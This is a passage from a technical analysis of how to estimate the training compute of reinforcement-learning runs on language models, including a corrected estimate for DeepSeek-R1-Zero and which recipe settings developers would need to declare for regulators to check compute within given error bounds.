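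There may be a simpler explanation for the guess of 1,024 questions. In the *Nature* paper, "training batch size" means the number of rollouts: 32 questions with 16 rollouts each make a batch size of 512. If the 1,024 in DeepSeek's earlier work also counted rollouts, it already included the 64 rollouts per question, and Erdil multiplied by 64 once too often. Without that multiplication, the other assumptions would have given

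8 × (37 × 10⁹) × (8,000 × 1,024 × 4,000) ≈ 9.7 × 10²¹ FLOP

This estimate is within a factor of two of the corrected total, but that would have been partly luck, because the remaining errors offset one another.

One run isn't enough to show how large such errors usually are, or whether outsiders tend to estimate too high. Erdil borrowed settings from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on short answers, and another developer's earlier work might have been a better or worse guide. Both figures are also calculations, because nobody outside DeepSeek has measured how much arithmetic the run performed.

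### Do the published settings agree with each other?

Guo and colleagues also state that the run made 1.6 passes through its training questions, which allows a check on the batch size. At 32 questions per step, 10,400 steps use 332,800 questions, counting repeats. Dividing by 1.6 gives a training set of about 208,000 questions.

The supplementary information lists far fewer:

| Type of question | Number |
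|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 |
| Programming competitions | 17,000 |
| Bug fixing | 8,000 |
| Science and technology | 22,000 |
| Logic | 15,000 |
| Total | 88,000 |

With 88,000 questions, the run would have made 3.8 passes. The list also has 78,000 general questions about helpfulness and harmlessness, but DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained only on tasks that a rule can score. Including the general questions would still give 2.0 passes. The later revision of the company's preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), repeats the settings and the question counts, so the mismatch remains.

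The most likely explanation is that the list describes the data for DeepSeek-R1 and that DeepSeek-R1-Zero had a larger set. The *Nature* paper cites the list when describing DeepSeek-R1's first reinforcement-learning stage, not when giving the settings for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. If the list does apply to DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the figure of 1.6 passes is right, the run used only about 141,000 questions. The compute would be 2.4 times lower, at about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, but the run would have had only 4,400 steps, which contradicts the stated total and the curves.

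The check still rules out the larger readings. If each step had used all 8,192 rollouts, 1.6 passes would require 3.3 million distinct questions. Erdil's settings imply 8.2 million questions in total, or 93 passes through the 88,000 on the list.

### What the chip-hours rule out

DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours, or 101,000 chip-hours, according to the supplementary information. Multiplying the chip-hours by a chip's peak rate gives the most arithmetic the chips could have performed, whatever the settings were.

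The peak rate depends on the chip version and the number format. Epoch AI assumed the slower version, with a peak of 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for 8-bit numbers and half that for 16-bit. The faster version can perform 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at 16 bits and twice that at 8 bits. Epoch AI uses this faster 16-bit rate in a later analysis of developers' spending. The last two columns show what share of the peak rate each estimate would require.

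| Chip version | Number format | Maximum for the run (FLOP) | Early estimate | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower | 16-bit | 2.7 × 10²³ | 223% | 6.3% |
| Slower | 8-bit | 5.5 × 10²³ | 112% | 3.1% |
| Faster | 16-bit | 3.6 × 10²³ | 169% | 4.8% |
| Faster | 8-bit | 7.2 × 10²³ | 84% | 2.4% |

The early estimate is impossible at 16-bit precision on either version of the chip, and at 8-bit precision on the version Erdil assumed. On the faster version, it would need every operation to be in 8-bit numbers and a utilisation of 84%, far above the usual range. Anyone who had known the chip-hours in January 2025 could have rejected the estimate without knowing the batch settings.

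The chip-hours cannot confirm the corrected figure, because they are consistent with any total below the maximum. The corrected figure implies a utilisation of between 2% and 6%, which is very low. An analyst who assumed 30% utilisation at the faster chip's 16-bit rate would have estimated 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which is much closer than the early estimate but still six times the corrected figure.

Waiting for long rollouts is a plausible reason for such low utilisation. Each iteration took 18 minutes on average, and the software had to wait for the longest of its 8,192 rollouts. Erdil puts the speed at which DeepSeek served the finished model at about 50 tokens per second. At that speed, a response of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes and one of 65,536 takes 22. If at least one rollout reached the limit in every iteration, the waiting would account for about 143 of the 198 hours. DeepSeek used speculative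 decoding to finish the longest rollouts sooner, so the real share may have been smaller. The software also moved models in and out of the chips' memory between the three modules.

### Why the early checks did not catch the error

One of Erdil's three plausibility checks on the estimate was how long the run would take. Generating 8,000 responses of 4,000 tokens one after another at 50 tokens per second would take seven to eight days, which seemed reasonable. The real run took just over eight days, but the agreement was a coincidence, because the run had 650 iterations instead of 8,000 and each took much longer than an average response would.

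The second check used DeepSeek's prices. Generating 2 trillion tokens would cost at most $2.2 million at the undiscounted price of $1.10 per million tokens, and about $600,000 at the discounted price, in line with Erdil's figure of $1 million for the run. Guo and colleagues put the cost at $202,000, assuming $2 per chip-hour. The 2.9 × 10¹⁰ tokens in the corrected count would have cost only $32,000 at the undiscounted price, so the price of serving a model was a poor guide to its training cost.

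The third check concerned utilisation. Erdil calculated that reinforcement learning could cost as much as pre-training only if its utilisation was around 5%, which he judged unrealistically low. With the corrected count and the same assumed peak rate, utilisation comes out at about 3%.

Erdil's cost estimate of $1 million was five times too high, while the FLOP estimate was 36 times too high. The FLOP estimate was further off because the assumed utilisation of 23% was about seven times too high. A cost that looks reasonable is weak evidence for a FLOP estimate when neither the token count nor the utilisation is known.

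The same gap produces very different estimates of how much of the training was reinforcement learning. The early estimate put DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at about 20% of the base model's pre-training compute. Khatri and colleagues give 3.75% and call it a share of compute, but it is a ratio of chip-hours. The corrected figure in FLOP is about 0.5%. The chip-hour share is higher because chip utilisation was much lower in reinforcement learning than in pre-training.

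### How other estimates reused the figure

A later issue of Epoch AI's newsletter used the early estimate of 6 × 10²³ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 to judge how far reasoning models could scale. OpenAI had not disclosed the compute for o1, its first reasoning model, so the article suggested the DeepSeek figure as a baseline because the two models had similar benchmark scores. It acknowledged that they might differ in size and training efficiency. OpenAI had also indicated that o3, the next model, used ten times as much training compute as o1. Multiplying the baseline by ten would give 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for o3 with the early estimate and 1.7 × 10²³ with the corrected one.

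The article then forecast that if the frontier was near DeepSeek-R1 and reasoning compute grew tenfold every three to five months, it would probably catch up with the largest training runs, at over 10²⁶ FLOP, by 2026. Starting 36 times lower would delay that by five to eight months at the same growth rate. It also predicted that growth would slow within about a year if reasoning compute was less than three orders of magnitude behind those runs. By the corrected figure, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was nearly four orders behind. The correction removes one of the main pieces of evidence for the forecast's starting point, but the forecast could still be right because OpenAI's models may have used far more compute than DeepSeek's.

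The second piece of evidence was Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, whose reinforcement learning took 140,000 H100 GPU-hours. Assuming 30% utilisation, the article estimated this at about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. At 5% utilisation, which is closer to what DeepSeek-R1-Zero achieved, it would be 2.5 × 10²² FLOP. Nvidia used different software and a different kind of model, so the lower figure is only a possibility. The article cited both models as examples of reasoning training above 10²³ FLOP, but DeepSeek-R1-Zero was well below that level, and Llama-Nemotron Ultra may have been too. The draft treaty's limit on post-training is also 10²³ FLOP, so DeepSeek's run would be over the limit by the early estimate but under it by the corrected figure.

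For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, the article had most of the recipe: 90 steps, 64 problems per step, 8 rollouts per problem and 14 billion parameters. Only the mean rollout length, 10,000 tokens, was a guess. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the article's estimate was about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Using 8 instead of 6 would raise this by a third, which is small compared with the error for DeepSeek.

Epoch AI does not appear to have published a correction. In April 2026, seven months after the *Nature* paper, its *Keeping up with the GPTs* put DeepSeek-R1's total training compute at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That total probably still includes the early estimate, because adding the estimate to the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training gives 3.9 × 10²⁴. With the corrected figure, the total would round to 3 × 10²⁴.

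This difference is minor for the model as a whole. Epoch AI's database labels a record "confident" if it is accurate within a factor of 3, and both totals would meet that standard. The reinforcement-learning part alone would be too far off for even the loosest label, "speculative", which allows a factor of 30.

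## Which settings must be declared to predict compute within a given error?

The terms from the earlier sections combine into one formula:

C ≈ N × [2 × (1 + a₁) × generated tokens + (2r + 2p + 6E) × (1 + a₂) × kept tokens] + 2 × J × judge tokens

Its inputs are

- generated tokens: all the text in the policy's rollouts, including rollouts that the run later discards
- kept tokens: what remains after discarding, counted once even if the policy trains on it several times
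- r and p: 1 if the run has a reference model or an old-policy pass, and 0 if it does not
- E: the number of times each kept token goes through the update, so that trained tokens are E × kept tokens
- a₁ and a₂: the attention ratios for generation and for the other passes, which are equal in a dense model
- J and judge tokens: the judge's active parameters, and all the tokens it reads and writes.

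Each additional judge or reward model adds a term of the same form as the last one. A PPO critic adds (2 + 6E) × its parameter count × the number of kept tokens.

### One recipe, term by term

Take a dense model with 32 billion parameters, 64 layers and an attention width of 8,192. Each of 500 iterations trains once on 128 prompts with 16 rollouts each. A rollout averages 8,000 tokens including the prompt, which makes 1,024,000 rollouts and 8.2 × 10⁹ kept tokens. Generation and one update take

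8 × (32 × 10⁹) × (8.2 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

The run also has a reference model and discards 20% of its generated tokens. Lengths vary up to a limit of 32,768 tokens, which puts the effective length at 10,000. The attention ratio is therefore 64 × 8,192 × 10,000 / (32 × 10⁹), or 16%. A judge with 8 billion parameters reads every generated rollout once and writes 1,000 tokens about it.

| Term | Added (10²¹ FLOP) | Running total (10²¹ FLOP) |
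|---|---|---|
| Generation and update (8N) | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| Reference model (2N) | 0.52 | 2.62 |
| Generating the discarded rollouts | 0.13 | 2.75 |
| Attention (16%) | 0.45 | 3.20 |
| Judge | 0.18 | 3.39 |

The full total is 62% higher than the 8N count. The judge's attention would add about another 1%, which the rest of this section leaves out.

### How errors combine

The compute estimate multiplies most of the settings together, so their errors multiply too. If an outsider guesses three times too many iterations and half the real length, the estimate is 1.5 times too high. In the worst case, all the errors push the estimate in the same direction, and the total error factor is the product of the individual factors. If the guesses are independent, some errors cancel, and the logarithm of the typical total error factor is the square root of the sum of the squared logarithms of the individual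 factors. Three settings that are each uncertain by a factor of 2 give a total error factor of 8 in the worst case and about 3.3 in the typical case.

An error in an added term, by contrast, affects the total only in proportion to that term's share. The judge accounts for 5% of the compute here, so doubling its size raises the total by 5% and omitting it lowers the total by the same amount. Overestimating the judge can cause a larger error than omitting it, since a judge ten times as large would raise the total by 49%.

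### Withholding one setting at a time

Suppose a developer declares everything about this run except one setting, and an outsider has to estimate the missing value. The ranges below mostly come from published runs. The number of iterations ranges from 101 steps in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a study of how imperfect judges affect training, to 7,400 steps in the longest run by Khatri and colleagues. The number of prompts per iteration ranges from 8 in *Tmax* (2026), a recipe for training agents to use a command line, to 512 in DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

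Response length is harder to bound. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), the median rollout of a 4-billion-parameter model grew from 521 tokens before reinforcement learning to 3,917 after, or from 6% to 48% of the 8,192 tokens allowed in evaluations. In *Olmo 3*, the mean response length was 45% of the maximum. A range of 10% to 50% of the maximum therefore seems reasonable for the average over a whole run.

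The third column gives the lowest and highest estimates as multiples of the real total. An outsider can minimize the largest possible error, measured as a ratio, by reporting the geometric mean of the two. The last column shows how far off that figure could be.

| Missing setting | Plausible range | Estimate / real total | Error factor of best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterations | 100 to 7,400 | 0.20 to 14.8 | 8.6 |
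| Prompts per iteration | 8 to 512 | 0.06 to 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Unit of a "batch size" of 2,048 | rollouts or prompts | 1.0 to 16 | 4.0 |
| Updates per iteration, if "500 steps" may mean updates | 1 to 16 | 0.06 to 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Rollouts per prompt | 8 to 64 | 0.50 to 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Active parameters | 10 to 100 billion | 0.44 to 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Mean length, if the maximum is declared | 3,300 to 16,400 | 0.38 to 2.3 | 2.5 |
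| Judge's size and calls per rollout | 3 to 32 billion, 1 to 8 calls | 0.97 to 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Uses of each batch | 1 to 4 | 1.0 to 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Share of tokens discarded | 0 to 67% | 0.94 to 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Reference model | yes or no | 0.82 to 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Old-policy pass | yes or no | 1.0 to 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Spread of lengths | effective length of 8,000 to 16,000 | 0.97 to 1.1 | 1.05 |
| Attention width | 5,120 to 8,192 | 0.95 to 1.0 | 1.03 |
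| Maximum length used as the mean | 32,768 instead of 8,000 | 5.3 | – |
| Total parameters used as active ones | 10 to 33 times too many | 8.3 to 27 | – |

The last two rows show the effect of wrong inputs rather than missing ones. The final row assumes a mixture-of-experts model with 32 billion active parameters and the same attention layers. Both mistakes are worse than omitting the setting, because a reader who knows that the mean length is missing can guess it within a factor of 2.5.

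If the developer withholds all four of iterations, prompts, rollouts per prompt and length, the worst-case error is a factor of about 480 and the typical error is a factor of about 27. This is how the early estimate for DeepSeek-R1-Zero could be nearly 100 times too high. However, treating prompts and rollouts per prompt as independent overstates the possible error, because developers trade one for the other. *Tmax*, for example, compared 32 prompts with 8 rollouts each against 8 prompts with 32 rollouts each. Multiplying the published ranges for the two settings gives a 512-fold range, but the number of rollouts per iteration varies only 32-fold, from 256 in *Tmax* to 8,192 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

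An undeclared reference model changes the total by only 18%, and the omission can be unintentional. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* states that any setting it does not list has the default value in verl's GRPO recipe, so a reader has to find the right version of verl to learn which passes took place.

Declaring a multiplier instead of the passes does not solve this problem. Sudalairaj and colleagues list the passes of their DAPO baseline as generation, a reference model and the update, which add up to 10N. They then use 12N because, they say, gradient accumulation and software inefficiencies raise the effective compute. Inefficiency slows the run but does not add 2N of arithmetic. DAPO usually has no reference model, and if this baseline had none, the right figure may be 8N, which would make the published 12N 50% too high.

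### The shortest declaration for each level of accuracy

How many settings a developer can omit depends on the worst case, in which the omitted settings all take the values in their ranges that raise the total most, or all take the values that lower it most. For the two percentage targets, the best estimate is the midpoint between the lowest and highest totals, and the error is a percentage of that estimate. The EU's 30% margin is also a percentage of the estimate.

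| Target | Settings to declare | Largest remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| Order of magnitude | active parameters, total rollouts used in training, maximum length | factor of 7.8 |
| Factor of two | active parameters, total rollouts used in training, mean length, uses of each batch, and each judge's size, calls and tokens per call | factor of 1.5 |
| 30% | the same, plus either the share of tokens discarded or the optional passes | 25% or 26% |
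| 10% | the same, plus both of these, the number of layers and the attention width | 5% |

Three numbers are enough to predict compute to within an order of magnitude. Declaring the total number of rollouts removes the need to declare iterations, prompts and rollouts per prompt separately, and avoids the ambiguities of "batch size" and "step".

To predict compute within a factor of two, the developer must declare the mean length instead of the maximum, the number of times each batch is used, and the details of the judge. Without the number of uses, the error could still reach a factor of 2.2, and without the details of the judge it could reach 2.9. If the run has no judge, the developer only needs to say so.

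For a 10% error limit, the settings leave an error of 5%, but approximations that did not matter at looser limits take up part of the margin. Counting the embedding table in N can make N several per cent too high. A mean length that leaves out the prompt makes the total slightly too low.

Other runs require somewhat different settings to be declared. When responses are longer, the attention settings are needed even for a looser error target. At a mean response length of 32,000 tokens, not knowing the attention width and the spread of lengths would by itself leave an error of about 20%. For agents, the mean length must include the text the policy reads, and the developer must say whether each turn became a separate training example.

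Some runs also use compute that none of these settings accounts for. *GradAlign* (2026) selects training problems by generating answers to many candidates, computing a gradient for each, and keeping the problems whose gradients point in the same direction as those of a validation set. Each round, selection takes about 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and the updates take 1.6 × 10¹⁹, so the paper reports an overhead of about 65%. This figure excludes the compute used to generate the training rollouts. If the policy generates new rollouts for training, they add about 0.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the overhead falls to about 50%. An estimate based on every standard setting but not the selection method would still be a third too low.

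### Can logged token totals replace the settings?

Training software can count tokens as it processes them. The rule in *Reuse your FLOPs* needs only N and the logged totals of generated and trained tokens, counting prompts in both. For the hypothetical run, it gives 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, excluding compute for the reference model, attention and the judge.

The two totals replace six settings: iterations, prompts, rollouts per prompt, mean length, the share discarded and the number of times each batch is used. They also cover methods where multiplying the settings would give the wrong result. In *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026), the policy trains again on stored rollouts from earlier iterations, so the number of trained tokens cannot be calculated from the number of new rollouts. The paper compares its method with ordinary GRPO using only token counts from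 the logs, since N is the same for both and cancels.

Estimating the reference pass's compute requires the number of kept tokens, which the log may not show separately. If the policy trained on each batch twice and a reader applied the reference model's 2N FLOPs per token to all trained tokens, the estimate for the hypothetical run would be about 12% too high.

The larger loss comes from attention. The same 8.2 × 10⁹ tokens could come from 1,024,000 rollouts of 8,000 tokens or 256,000 rollouts of 32,000. If all rollouts in each case were equally long, attention would add 13% to compute in the first case and 52% in the second. If the mean rollout length could be anything from 1,000 tokens to the limit of 32,768, total compute would be uncertain by 19%, or by 50% with a limit of 131,072.

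Declaring the number of rollouts as well gives the mean length and reduces the 19% to 14%. The rest depends on how widely the lengths vary, and one more logged number would settle it:

attention FLOP per forward pass = 2 × layers × attention width × (sum of squared lengths)

Software can add up the squared lengths as easily as the lengths. Ding and colleagues come close to this by calculating compute at every step from the logged average prompt and response lengths. Their method accounts for responses getting longer during a run, but not for differences in length between responses within a step.

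*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) shows that a good declaration can be short. It gives N as 3.09 billion, calculates the number of generated tokens from the logged mean length over 300 iterations, and counts 10N FLOP per token for generation, the update and the reference model. It also gives a total of 5.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP at 12N per token, in case the software recomputed the old probabilities. That total implies about 14 million tokens.

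The count excludes prompts and judge calls. Judge calls outnumbered rollouts because some responses needed two calls and the software retried failed calls. A judge with more than about 15 billion active parameters would have used more compute than the policy just by reading each response once. A recipe that reports token totals from the policy's log should therefore report the same pair of totals for every judge.

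### What four published recipes leave open

The table applies the list to four open reports. The totals cover only the policy, use a multiplier of 8, and assume each batch is used once. For *Olmo 3*, the range allows for a discarded share of up to two-thirds and an attention ratio of up to 54%, the highest ratio possible with the hypothetical model's dimensions.

| Report and model | Settings published | Left to estimate | Policy compute (FLOP) | Error factor |
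|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3*, 32 billion parameters | steps, prompts, rollouts per prompt, mean length | share discarded, attention | 2.9 × 10²¹ to 6.6 × 10²¹ | 1.5 |
| Khatri and colleagues, longest run, 8 billion | steps, batch size, rollouts per prompt, length limits | mean length, share discarded | 2.2 × 10²¹ to 1.2 × 10²² | 2.3 |
| *Tmax*, 8 billion | steps, prompts, rollouts per prompt, maximum length | mean length, treatment of turns | 2.9 × 10¹⁹ to 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |
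| *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, 8 billion | steps, prompts, rollouts per prompt, maximum length, criteria per judge call | mean length, judge tokens | 3.1 × 10¹⁸ to 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 |

All four recipes predict compute to within an order of magnitude, but only *Olmo 3* gets within a factor of two. The others mainly lack the mean length, which their developers could get from a training log. Including it would reduce the error for Khatri and colleagues' run from a factor of 2.3 to about 1.2. Their row assumes that the batch size of 2,048 counts rollouts, as the chip-hours suggest. Without the chip-hours to check this, the error factor would be about 9.

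The figure for *Tmax* holds only if each rollout went through the update as one sequence. The recipe allows 64 tool steps. If the software turned every step into a separate training example with the full history, a 64-step rollout would take up to 25 times as much compute.

In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, the judge could use more compute than everything else combined. It assesses three criteria per call, so with 12 criteria it would read each response four times. Without a cache, this takes 8J per response token, compared with 8N for the policy, so a judge the same size as the policy would double the total. The researchers arranged the prompts so that the conversation could be cached where the provider supported it, but the saving depends on how often the cache was used.

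### Missing settings and false ones

An outsider can see how much less precise a missing setting makes the estimate, but a false setting shifts the estimate without widening its range. If the developer of the hypothetical run declared 32 prompts per iteration instead of 128, the estimate would be four times too low but look just as precise.

A declared setting can be false without any intent to deceive. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* notes that its training log records a penalty coefficient of 0.1 that never enters the objective. Someone with only the log would wrongly assume that training needed a reference model, and might count 10N instead of 8N.

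*ToolAnchor* (2026), a paper on training agents to use tools, lists the "number of rollouts" as 3,000, with a rollout batch size of 32, 16 samples per prompt and a global batch size of 512. Since 32 × 16 = 512, the batch of 32 must count prompts, and each iteration has one update. But the 3,000 could count single rollouts, prompts or iterations, which would mean a total of 3,000, 48,000 or 1,536,000 rollouts respectively. The last is the most likely, because the first would mean fewer than six iterations. Even then, the 3,000 might be a planned maximum. Declaring the total number of rollouts generated would remove the doubt.

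Redundant declarations of this kind are unnecessary for the estimate but can expose a contradiction:

| Extra declaration | What it must agree with | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Total rollouts | iterations × prompts × rollouts per prompt | meaning of "step" and "batch size" |
| Size of the training set and passes through it | iterations × prompts | iterations, prompts |
| Generated tokens | generated rollouts × mean length | length |
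| Trained tokens | generated tokens × (1 − share discarded) × uses of each batch | discarding, batch reuse |
| Chip type and chip-hours | a maximum that the total cannot exceed | overstated totals |

The hypothetical run would make four passes over a training set of 16,000 prompts. A developer who declared 32 prompts per iteration would also have to declare one pass to keep the figures consistent.

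Chip-hours are much more useful for detecting overstated compute than understated compute. Suppose the policy's part of the run took 10,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The chips could have performed 3.6 × 10²² FLOP, so the real total of 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOP implies 9% utilisation. The false recipe with 32 prompts implies 2.2%, which is low but within the range that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's corrected total implies. An overstated recipe would exceed what the chips could perform only above about 11 times the real total.

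The recipe must also explain what the chip-hours measure. *Olmo 3* reports that inference took about five times as much compute as training for the 32-billion-parameter model, but this ratio compares GPU use. A reader who applied it to FLOP would count 36N FLOP per trained token instead of 8N to 12N.

Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator should treat a more than tenfold gap between the recipe estimate and the chip-time estimate as evidence of non-compliance. The apparent twelvefold gap in the Thomson models' continued pre-training would exceed that limit, but concealment is an unlikely cause because the declared figure is the higher one. The report by Chen and colleagues states the 6ND formula in a paragraph headed as a cross-check but does not calculate the result, which would have revealed the discrepancy.

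A developer who changes every figure consistently can still pass all of these tests. In the example, the developer would declare 32 prompts, one pass, a quarter of the rollouts and a quarter of the tokens. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a provider's own figures cannot detect such fraud. They propose also using records outside the provider's control, such as a cloud company's billing and workload data, and estimating chip-hours from energy consumption. These records could show that a declared run was too small for the hardware time it used. To reveal a fourfold understatement, they would also have to include the utilisation the chips achieved, because the hours alone are consistent with both recipes.
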